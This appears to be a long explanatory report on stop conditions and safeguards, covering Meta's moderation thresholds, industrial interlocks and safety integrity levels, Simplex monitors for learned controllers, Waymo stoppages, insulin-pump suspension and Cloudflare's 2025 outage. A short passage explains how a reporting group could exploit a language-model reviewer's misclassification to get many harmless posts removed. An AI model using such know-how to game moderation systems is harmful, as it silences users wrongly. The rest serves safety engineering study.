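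A higher threshold is meant to reduce removals, so a drop in removals doesn't by itself make the policy a failure. Whether it failed depends on how much more harmful content users saw. Meta describes prevalence as steady in most categories in its reports, but the share of Facebook views going to violent and graphic content roughly tripled in 18 months, an increase of about 14 views in every 10,000.

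It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from the higher threshold. Meta attributed the increase in early 2025 partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, and the next increase entirely to that effort. It attributed the third-quarter increase largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples used to measure prevalence, and the 2026 increase to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announced that the company would start using AI to measure prevalence, which makes the latest figures harder to compare with older ones.

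A better classifier can reduce missed harm without a lower threshold. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. The share of removals that were wrong stayed near 9%.

#### Criticism from the Oversight Board and others

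The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, objected to how the company made the change. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says Meta announced the change "hastily" and published nothing about any prior study of its effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis, which global averages like those in the table can't show.

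EFF, a US digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes. It has also argued that Meta knows too little about many languages and cultures, which leads to wrongful removals, and called on the company to cover more languages.

Meta has since automated more of the work. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says these systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some Meta employees told the Guardian the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Both accounts could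 be true, because the systems could do better on average but worse in some languages.

### Who pays for each error

A wrongful removal mostly harms the person who posted, and the amount of harm depends heavily on timing. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, in the middle of a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators were locked out for several hours. On an ordinary day, few people would have noticed. If an appeal restores an account only after a protest has ended, the organizers have already lost the audience for it.

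According to Wallace, Meta first blamed an unusual burst of activity, such as posts, shares or comments. A day later it said its security systems had detected someone using a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts. If the first explanation was right, the trigger signal was badly chosen, because a protest group will be most active on the day of its protest. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error, and asked why the account was not in a Meta program that guarantees human review for important civic groups.

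Prominent users can sometimes get such protection after a mistake. That same month, Meta restricted ad accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign for re-election. A court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta denied favoring either side and blamed technical errors. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. A deadline like this reduces the harm from each false stop, though not the number of false stops. It also requires reviewers, and Meta can't offer it to every user whose post it removes.

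Even one removal can matter to people who earn money on a platform. The Oversight Board made this point about a drag artist whose video Meta took down because it mistook the performer's self-description for a slur. Losing an account is worse. Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* reports the Board's view that a permanent ban can cut people off from important contacts and damage their mental health and finances.

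When a platform misses a violation, it often harms someone who never posted anything. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that published images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the threats promptly, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. Figures on successful appeals against removals don't include victims like these.

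A wrongful removal does little harm to the platform itself. The platform has to review the removal if the user appeals, and it gets some bad publicity if the user is famous. Users did not appeal 97% of YouTube's removals in 2020, and those removals did YouTube almost no harm, whether they were right or wrong.

### Forcing a stop by mass reporting

Some false stops are deliberate. In mass reporting, a group reports the same harmless post or account to get it removed. If a certain number of reports automatically blocks a post, a group with enough members or fake accounts can block any post it chooses. If a report only starts a review, the group succeeds only when the reviewer makes a mistake.

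Any logged-in user can report a YouTube video, but human reviewers decide whether it breaks the rules, according to YouTube's help pages. Human review is a strong defense against wrongful removals, though repeated reports can weaken it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts. If 50 people report the same harmless post and each report gets a separate, independent review, there is a 64% chance that at least one reviewer removes it. If the platform combines the reports into one review, the chance stays at 2%.

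Combining reports doesn't help when the group spreads them across an account's posts. If it reports 500 harmless posts by the same person, about ten will come down at that error rate, which might be enough for a suspension. A platform could limit the damage by withholding strikes until a second person confirms the violation, much as YouTube withheld most strikes for unreviewed removals in 2020. It could also give less weight to users whose past reports were usually wrong. EU law instead gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations that national regulators have approved for their expertise.

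When a language model reviews reports, a group gains little by reporting the same post 50 times, because the model is likely to classify it the same way each time. But if the group finds a kind of harmless post that the model misclassifies, it can report every similar post by its target and may get most of them removed.

Meta's 2025 changes may have made mass reporting more tempting. For less severe violations, the company now relies more on users' reports and less on its own scanning. This prevents many accidental false stops, because the classifier no longer acts on posts nobody minds. It also gives people who report posts more influence over which ones Meta reviews.

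## How do industrial interlocks work, and do they carry over to machine learning?

The main idea behind industrial interlocks carries over well to learned controllers, because a separate, simpler system can stop or replace the controller without modelling how it makes decisions. This works best when instruments can measure the hazard directly, as with high pressure or temperature, and much less well when the controller makes poor choices while keeping every reading within its limits.

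Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with interlocks. A chemical plant usually has one control system that runs production and may adjust hundreds of valves to save energy and keep quality steady. A second system only stops production, in response to a few dangerous events. It is simple enough that engineers can test nearly every case it will meet, and because it is separate, a fault in the main controller can't disable it. Knight Capital's router lacked this separation. It enforced its own order limit, which engineers disabled when they moved the counter it depended on.

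IEC 61508, the main international standard, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state in response to a specific hazardous event. That definition appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Among ways to reduce risk, IEC 61508 ranks designing the hazard away first, protective devices second, and warning users last. For example, a vessel that can withstand the highest pressure its pump can produce may not need a pressure trip.

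### A pressure trip, step by step

Suppose a pump feeds gas into a vessel that becomes dangerous above 600 psi (pounds per square inch). A typical trip works like this:

1. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends its reading as an electric current. On a common scale, 4 milliamps means zero pressure and 20 means the top of the range. With a range of 0–1,000 psi, 600 psi gives 13.6 milliamps.
2. A small safety computer, separate from the plant's main controller, compares the current with the trip level.
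3. If the current is too high, the computer cuts the power to an electric pilot valve, which releases the compressed air that holds the feed valve open.
4. A spring closes the feed valve.
5. The valve stays closed until an operator resets the trip, even if the pressure falls.

If the sensor's wire breaks, the current drops to zero. The computer can distinguish this from low pressure because a working sensor never sends less than about 4 milliamps. Designers usually arrange the other parts so that a loss of power or air also closes the valve. Many faults that would have caused missed stops then cause false stops instead. This design makes sense only if closing the valve is safe, which isn't true of every process.

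### Safety integrity levels

An interlock may sit idle for years, so engineers judge it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will fail when needed. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems* explains that IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how reliably they work. The table gives the range of failure probabilities at each level for interlocks that have to act no more than once a year.

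| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

How reliable an interlock must be depends on how often the danger arises and how bad the accident would be. If pressure gets out of control once every ten years, an automatic shutdown that fails one time in 100 would fail to stop it about once every 1,000 years.

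Testing matters as much as the quality of the parts, because a valve can rust open without anyone noticing. If a valve sticks about once every 50 years and engineers test it once a year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability of finding it stuck when it's needed is therefore about 0.01 (1/50 × 1/2). Testing every three months would cut this to 0.0025. IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries, covers these checks. iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016* lists setting up maintenance and "proof-testing" programs among the standard's uses.

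### Voting among sensors

A single sensor can miss a danger or trip falsely, so plants often install two or three and combine their outputs by voting. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each has a 0.01 chance of missing a dangerous pressure and a 0.01 chance of giving a false trip in any month.

With one-of-two voting, either sensor can stop the plant. The system misses a stop only if both sensors fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But a false signal from either sensor causes a false stop, with a probability of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. With two-of-three voting, at least two sensors must be wrong to cause an error. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of each kind of error is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003.

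| Rule | Missed stop, per dangerous event | False stop, per month |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

One-of-two voting misses the fewest stops, but it is rarely the best value. Suppose a plant earns $20,000 an hour and needs 24 hours to restart, so each false stop costs $480,000. Over ten years, one-of-two voting would cause about 2.4 false stops, costing $1.1 million, while false stops under two-of-three voting would cost about $17,000. If dangerous pressure occurs once in that time, one-of-two voting is the better choice only if a missed stop costs more than about $5.7 billion.

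#### Shared causes of failure

Real sensors don't fail independently. One technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or a single frost may block all their pipes. If 5% of each sensor's missed stops come from causes that affect every sensor at once, those causes add 0.0005 to the probability of a missed stop under any of the voting rules. The probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006 for one-of-two voting, and from 0.0003 to about 0.0008 for two-of-three. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring either figure below 0.0005.

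Sensors are also only one part of the trip. If all three sensors feed a single valve that sticks 1% of the time, the trip still fails about 1% of the time, even if the sensor voting works perfectly.

Shared causes are an even bigger problem for software, because identical copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* suggests varying the training data, development teams, sensors and hardware across learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety systems for autonomous machines, notes that learned components tend to share design faults and favors backups that use a different kind of algorithm or sensor.

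### False trips and bypassed interlocks

A false trip stops production and then forces a restart, which can be dangerous in itself. In May 2018, a fire during a reactor startup at Kuraray's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, injured 23 workers. In *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found common themes with a 2014 accident at a nearby DuPont plant, where a toxic release during startup killed four employees. Kuraray's restart followed planned maintenance, not a false trip, but each false trip adds a restart that the plant would otherwise avoid.

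Kuraray's reactor had an interlock that would have opened a cooling valve at very high pressure. During a startup, somebody had left a manual valve closed, which held up the transfer of a cleaning fluid. Operators disabled the interlock while they looked for the cause, and it stayed off as the startup continued.

Meanwhile, ethylene that should have been a gas was condensing into cold liquid in the reactor. For eight hours, nobody recognized that the low temperature was abnormal. Kuraray had disabled the reactor's two low-temperature alarms as part of an effort to manage its alarms. Operators then heated the reactor while adding more ethylene. Their overnight instructions set a target of 595 psi, although the written procedure allowed only 495 psi under those conditions.

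The interlock had been disabled, so it did not act when the pressure rose too far. The emergency relief valve opened as designed, but its pipe pointed sideways into an area where contractors were working. The valve released 2,347 pounds of ethylene in less than three minutes, and welding probably ignited the gas. Even a working interlock might not have cooled the reactor quickly enough to prevent this. The CSB concluded that following the written procedure would have prevented the accident, so the disabled interlock was one failure among several.

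Other bypasses have had worse results. At Formosa Plastics in Illinois in 2004, a bypass allowed a worker to open the bottom valve of a full, pressurized reactor. The resulting explosion killed five people. In 2008 a tank exploded at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia, killing two workers. An interlock should have kept a reactive chemical out of the tank until the tank contained enough solvent. Staff had bypassed the interlock, as they had in earlier operations "with managers' knowledge", according to a CSB statement quoted in ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. In *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion* (2011), the CSB told Bayer to consider deliberate bypasses in all its hazard studies.

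False trips may lead people to bypass interlocks. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, lists intermittent faults among the reasons for bypasses, along with maintenance, troubleshooting, higher production and convenience. But operators at Kuraray were dealing with a blocked transfer, not a false trip. These accidents show what a bypass can do, but not how many bypasses false trips cause.

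Even short bypasses can make an interlock much less reliable. Suppose an interlock has a failure probability of 0.002, which puts it in SIL 2. If operators bypass it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, the probability rises to about 0.012, which is only SIL 1. The probability would be even higher if most bypasses occur during startups, when pressure is hardest to control.

The center recommends time limits, management approval and a display that lists every disabled safety system. These measures help only if people follow them. US workplace-safety regulators cited Kuraray for not following its own bypass procedure. Kuraray later began a project to install new safety systems, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

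False alarms can also distract operators from real ones. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, and a presidential commission found that the unimportant ones kept operators from concentrating on the important ones. Plants therefore have good reason to remove alarms, but Kuraray's missing temperature alarms show the risk of removing one that seems unimportant because the danger it warns of is rare.

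### Switching to a proven controller

Interlocks usually shut equipment down. The Simplex architecture instead keeps it running under a simpler controller. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- **A high-performance controller**, often a learned one, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety.
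- **A safe controller**, which uses simple rules or well-understood control methods.
- **A monitor**, which decides which of the two is in charge.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only needs to be a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety. It doesn't have to match the learned controller. Because the equipment keeps running under the safe controller, a false stop often loses only some efficiency. By the break-even rule, that justifies a more sensitive monitor than a full shutdown would.

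The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while there is still time to recover. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C and a bad decision could warm it by half a degree per minute. The monitor checks the temperature every two minutes, and the safe controller needs six minutes to stop a rise. The room could therefore warm for eight minutes after the last acceptable reading, a rise of 4°C, so the monitor must switch at 23°C. If the safe controller needed only two minutes, the threshold could be 25°C.

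A slow fallback therefore costs money even if nothing goes wrong, because it keeps the learned controller out of the warmer range where it would save the most energy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. The paper's system has several safe controllers and calculates the range from which each can recover under current conditions. Switching between them gives the learned controller a wider range to operate in. The system kept the robot safe when faults were deliberately introduced, and it also protected a controller trained by imitation.

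Simplex needs a restart rule too. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. Like the hotel cooling controller's two thresholds, the stability requirement helps prevent repeated switching.

### Limits on actions

A safeguard can also change a controller's individual decisions without replacing the controller. A simple version limits each setting, for example by keeping a fan at or above 30% speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes such limits, which a controller can guarantee, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. For example, a controller can always enforce a minimum fan speed, but it may fail to keep a room below a maximum temperature because the temperature also depends on the weather and the servers.

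Correcting bad actions before they take effect seems to work better than relying on training alone. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected in this way. It exceeded temperature limits far less often than a controller whose training only penalized violations, and it still saved a substantial amount of power.

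TR 5469 warns that simple caps can restrict a learned controller so much that it ends up copying the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. A more flexible limit depends on the state of the equipment, and might allow large changes when a room is cool but only small ones near the maximum temperature. Designing such a limit requires a reliable model of how quickly the room heats up.

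### What a fixed limit misses

A pressure trip catches any fault that raises the pressure, even one nobody imagined, but it can't catch a bad decision that leaves the pressure normal. A learned controller might make a slightly impure product, wear out a pump by switching it too often, or waste energy for months, all without crossing a limit.

A monitor could catch such errors by comparing the controller's decisions with those of a simpler model. But the two will also disagree when the learned controller's decision is better. Google's cooling system surprised its operators by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy. A monitor that treated every unusual decision as a fault might have blocked this. If a simple model could always distinguish good decisions from bad ones, the plant would have little need for the learned controller.

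Anomaly detectors look for inputs unlike those in the training data, because a learned controller's behavior on such inputs is largely untested. Checking each sensor's range separately is not enough, because every reading can be normal while the combination is new. For example, a controller may have seen cold weather and heavily loaded servers many times, but never both together.

Range checks can also give many false alarms. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that uses about 80 measurements, updated every two to five minutes. If each measurement stayed within its usual range 99.9% of the time and varied independently of the others, at least one would be out of range in 7.7% of readings. At one reading every five minutes, that is about 22 alarms a day. Real measurements tend to move together,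 so alarms would occur less often, but one hot afternoon could push dozens of measurements out of range at once.

A detector that checks combinations may catch more real problems, but it still measures novelty, not harm. New servers, a heat wave or a recalibrated thermometer can produce unfamiliar data that the controller handles well.

The controller's confidence is another possible signal. Google's system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. This removes some bad choices, but TR 5469 cautions that learned classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Small changes to the input can cause such errors, even when the data look familiar.

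These weaknesses suggest using the two kinds of signal differently. A high temperature is good enough evidence to stop a controller automatically. An unfamiliar combination of readings is usually better used to alert an engineer, or to switch to a safe controller if switching would cause little disruption.

### Learned controllers in service

Learned controllers have run real equipment for long periods, usually with several safeguards. The table compares four deployments and trials. Their savings aren't directly comparable because each project used a different baseline.

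| Site | Reported saving | Compared with | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | About 30% of cooling energy | Past performance | Two sets of checks, rule-based backup, human override |
| University and commercial building, 2022 | About 9% and 13% of energy | Existing controller | Limits on actions and sensor readings, rule-based backup |
| Data centre in China, 2024 | 14–21% of cooling energy | Conventional controllers | Penalties for high temperatures in training, gradual expansion |
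| ENEOS Materials chemical plant, Japan, 2022–23 | 40% of steam | Manual control | 35-day trial before longer use |

Google's system has the most detailed list of safeguards. Every five minutes, software in the cloud chooses settings and checks them against the operators' constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks them again before acting. According to Gamble and Gao, Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning (software that learns from rewards) because Google may have used a different kind of predictive control.

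Zhan and colleagues trained their controller entirely on past records from the data centre. The operator first let it run four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. During the early tests, conventional controllers on the other units could have compensated for some of its mistakes. Over more than 2,000 hours, the controller never broke a temperature limit.

That is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is a short record by the standards of functional safety. If violations occur at random, 2,000 hours without one shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 670 hours, or once a month. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years would take about 30 years without a violation. An independent interlock avoids this problem because engineers can test it without waiting for the controller to fail.

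Zhan and colleagues also compared methods in a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit. Two of the other learned controllers used less energy but let the room get too warm. Learned controllers for the same task can therefore differ greatly in safety, and the one that saves the most energy may be the worst choice.

The chemical plant is the harder case for a Simplex design. Yokogawa (2023) reports that its AI ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by heating them, for 35 days in early 2022. After a maintenance shutdown, it ran until the company formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa observed no problems, although the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year. AI control has become an ordinary part of the plant's work, according to the company's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*.

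Experienced staff had adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic controllers could not handle this operation. Those staff are the obvious fallback, but they may lose the skill to take over if the AI runs the column for years. An automatic safe controller could still shut the column down, since that is much easier than running it well.

The same AI model also kept working after the plant made modifications during the shutdown, and PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that it needed no retraining. An anomaly detector might well have flagged the modified plant as unfamiliar, and stopping the controller for that reason would have been a false stop.

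### What the standards say about AI

Functional safety standards barely address machine learning, and some forbid it in safety functions. TR 5469 offers advice but sets no mandatory requirements, as Nemko Digital, a company that advises on AI rules, points out. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it. The first part covers requirements, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* dates that project to May 2024. The second gives guidance, including on using conventional safety functions to protect systems that contain AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

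TR 5469 classifies AI partly by its role. The strictest treatment applies when AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety function, such as a learned monitor that can shut down a plant. If engineers can't show that this AI has the properties needed for safety, the report identifies no suitable way to reduce the risk enough. The least strict treatment applies when AI is separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. Existing standards then suffice, even if the AI keeps learning while it runs.

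Even with a separate interlock, a learned controller can affect safety by changing how often the interlock has to act, so TR 5469 puts such AI in a stricter category than its easiest one. Suppose the old controller let pressure reach the trip level once every ten years, and the interlock has a failure probability of 0.01. On average, the interlock would miss one stop every 1,000 years. If a learned controller saves money by running closer to the limit and reaches the trip level once a year, the same interlock would miss one every 100 years. Engineers would then need an interlock ten times as reliable to restore the original level of risk.

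## When is stopping itself the danger?

Stopping is the danger when the stopped system, or whatever replaces it, does more harm than the running system would have. This can happen even when the stop condition works as designed. A driverless car that halts because its software has low confidence about a junction won't run anyone over, but it may block a fire engine.

How long the stop lasts matters as much as how bad it is. Suppose the running system would have kept doing *r* dollars of harm per minute for another *T* minutes, and the stopped system does *s* dollars of harm per minute for *D* minutes. The stop is worthwhile only if

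*r* × *T* > *s* × *D*

For example, a stop might prevent five minutes of harm at $1,000 per minute but cost $50 for each minute the system is off. If nobody restarts the system within 100 minutes, the stop costs more than it saves.

### Cars that stop in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), 130,000 customers had no power at one point, and several of Waymo's driverless taxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

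Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a backlog of confirmation checks. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a check before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars requested checks at once that the requests piled up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

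This fallback depended on remote workers, who could answer only a limited number of requests at a time. Suppose five people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer ten per minute. Cars hardly wait when five requests arrive per minute, but at 15 per minute the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another ten minutes. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

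The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Such an emergency could leave more cars needing help while cutting their connection to it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

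Waymo then paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was much safer than halting in a lane, but a car has to be working well enough to find a parking space. Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should mean fewer stops, but also fewer checks on the cars' decisions.

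California's newer rules, announced on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *DMV Latest News*), also treat a stationary car as a possible hazard. Local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News.

#### California's freeway bar

A stop that takes effect between trips avoids most of these problems. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). By late July the cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

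The fix failed. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or injury. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

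The freeway ban did not apply to ordinary streets, so many riders could still take a slower route in a Waymo. Others presumably switched to cars with human drivers. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways, the risk of such a crash would be more than five times as high for each mile driven by a human instead.

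But the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about work zones. Road workers also face the most risk there, while riders get the benefit of the service. Barring the cars only from freeways with active work zones would have affected riders less, but it would have relied on the cars or Waymo's maps to identify those zones, and that identification is what had failed.

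#### False emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a stop condition that acts within a fraction of a second, and a false stop can cause a rear-end crash. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update led to false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into sudden braking in about 416,000 Teslas using driver-assistance features. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, or about one per 1,200 cars. This isn't an error rate, because many drivers never complain and some cars may brake falsely several times.

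Lighter braking makes a false stop less dangerous. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time, a car braking hard, at 8 meters per second squared, slows by 27 mph, and the gap between the two cars shrinks by nine meters. At a quarter of that braking rate, the car slows by about 7 mph and the gap shrinks by just over two meters. A car could therefore brake lightly on weak evidence and fully once the evidence is stronger, though this leaves less room to stop if the obstacle is real.

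### Insulin pumps that pause themselves

The best evidence for a harm-triggered stop comes from medicine, because researchers have tested one in a randomized trial. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures or coma. Hypoglycemia is especially dangerous at night, when the person may sleep through an alarm.

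Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested a pump that stops delivering insulin for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reads 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) or less. Patients could raise this threshold to as high as 90 mg/dL. The trial, ASPIRE In-Home, included 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial period. For three months, 121 used the pump with the automatic stop and 126 used a similar pump without it.

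| Result | With automatic stop | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time episodes per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average severity of an episode (mg/dL below 65, times minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Patients with a severe episode | 0 | 4 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

Episodes were 31.8% less frequent and, on average, 37.5% less severe. Multiplying frequency by severity suggests that total exposure to low glucose at night fell by about 57%. The result on severe episodes is weaker, because even if the stop made no difference, chance alone would put all four patients in the comparison group about 7% of the time.

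Long-term average glucose, measured by glycated hemoglobin, was almost the same in both groups, which suggests that repeated stops did not leave patients with too little insulin. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis, and patients knew which pump they had. But a sensor recorded the main results, so patients' expectations could affect them only by changing how patients behaved.

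Many stops were probably unnecessary. The pumps stopped about 5.4 times per person per week at night, while people in the comparison group had 2.2 episodes of low glucose. The counts aren't fully comparable, because an episode counted only if glucose stayed below a slightly lower level than the one that stopped the pumps for more than 20 minutes. The sensor was also off by an average of 13.6%, or nearly 10 mg/dL at the threshold.

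These false stops did little harm because most were short. The median night-time stop lasted 12 minutes, and only a fifth lasted the full two hours. When a two-hour stop ended, a third of glucose readings were still below 70 mg/dL, so the stop did not always bring glucose back up in time. Two hours after insulin resumed, glucose was above 200 mg/dL in 26% of cases, which is too high but much less urgent than a coma.

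The insulin pump restarts by itself after two hours, even if nobody responds, unlike a pressure trip, which stays shut until an operator resets it. The pump's stop needs a time limit because a person who goes without insulin for long enough can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

#### From stopping to adjusting

Newer systems adjust the dose continuously instead of only stopping it. In a hybrid closed loop, software raises or lowers background insulin as glucose changes, and the user still requests doses for meals. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* compared 1,680 days of closed-loop treatment with 1,680 days on other pumps. Adults had 1.27 episodes of low glucose per week with the closed loop and 2.48 without it.

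Pooled trials support this. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes* found that automated systems cut time with low glucose by about 20 minutes a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found a reduction of only about five minutes a day, but the young patients' time in the target range rose by 11.5 percentage points, or nearly three hours a day, mostly because they spent less time with high glucose.

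An insulin pump that can only stop delivery can't treat high glucose. Graded action can, because it raises the dose as well as lowering it, but software that can raise a dose can also give too much, a risk that a simple stop avoids. The case for graded action is therefore strongest where the system can reliably tell when to raise the dose and when to lower it, as it can with glucose sensors.

### Failing open and failing closed

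Cloudflare routes and filters traffic for many of the world's websites. One of its tools uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, so that site owners can block bots. On 18 November 2025 a fault in this tool stopped most of the company's core traffic. Cloudflare (2025) describes the sequence in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*:

1. The model reads a file listing the features it uses, meaning the traits of a request that help it recognize a bot. Cloudflare updates the file every few minutes.
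2. A change to a database caused duplicate entries, which more than doubled the length of the list.
3. The software that reads the file reserved memory for no more than 200 features. It normally used about 60.
4. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages.
5. Because only part of the database had changed, good and bad files alternated at first. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack.
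6. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers restored an earlier file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

The limit of 200 features worked as a crude stop condition. It caught a bad file, but it triggered a crash and had no fallback.

A check fails closed if it lets nothing through when it breaks, and fails open if it lets everything through. Cloudflare's newer software failed closed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots also blocked human visitors. A check that keeps running after a fault therefore doesn't necessarily fail open, because the result depends on how other systems interpret its default value.

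For a bot filter, failing open is usually better, because a few hours of extra bots do less damage than turning away every visitor. Checks that protect something valuable are usually better off failing closed.

| Check that breaks | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot filter on a website | Bots get in | Nobody gets in | Open |
| Login check | Strangers may get in | Staff are locked out | Closed, with an emergency route |
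| Size limit on trading orders | Mistaken orders reach the market | The firm can't place orders | Closed for new orders, open for cancellations |
| Monitor on a trial of a new ranking | The trial runs unwatched | Users return to the old ranking | Closed |

Cloudflare's own login product failed closed during the outage. Users couldn't sign in, but nobody reached a protected application without passing the check.

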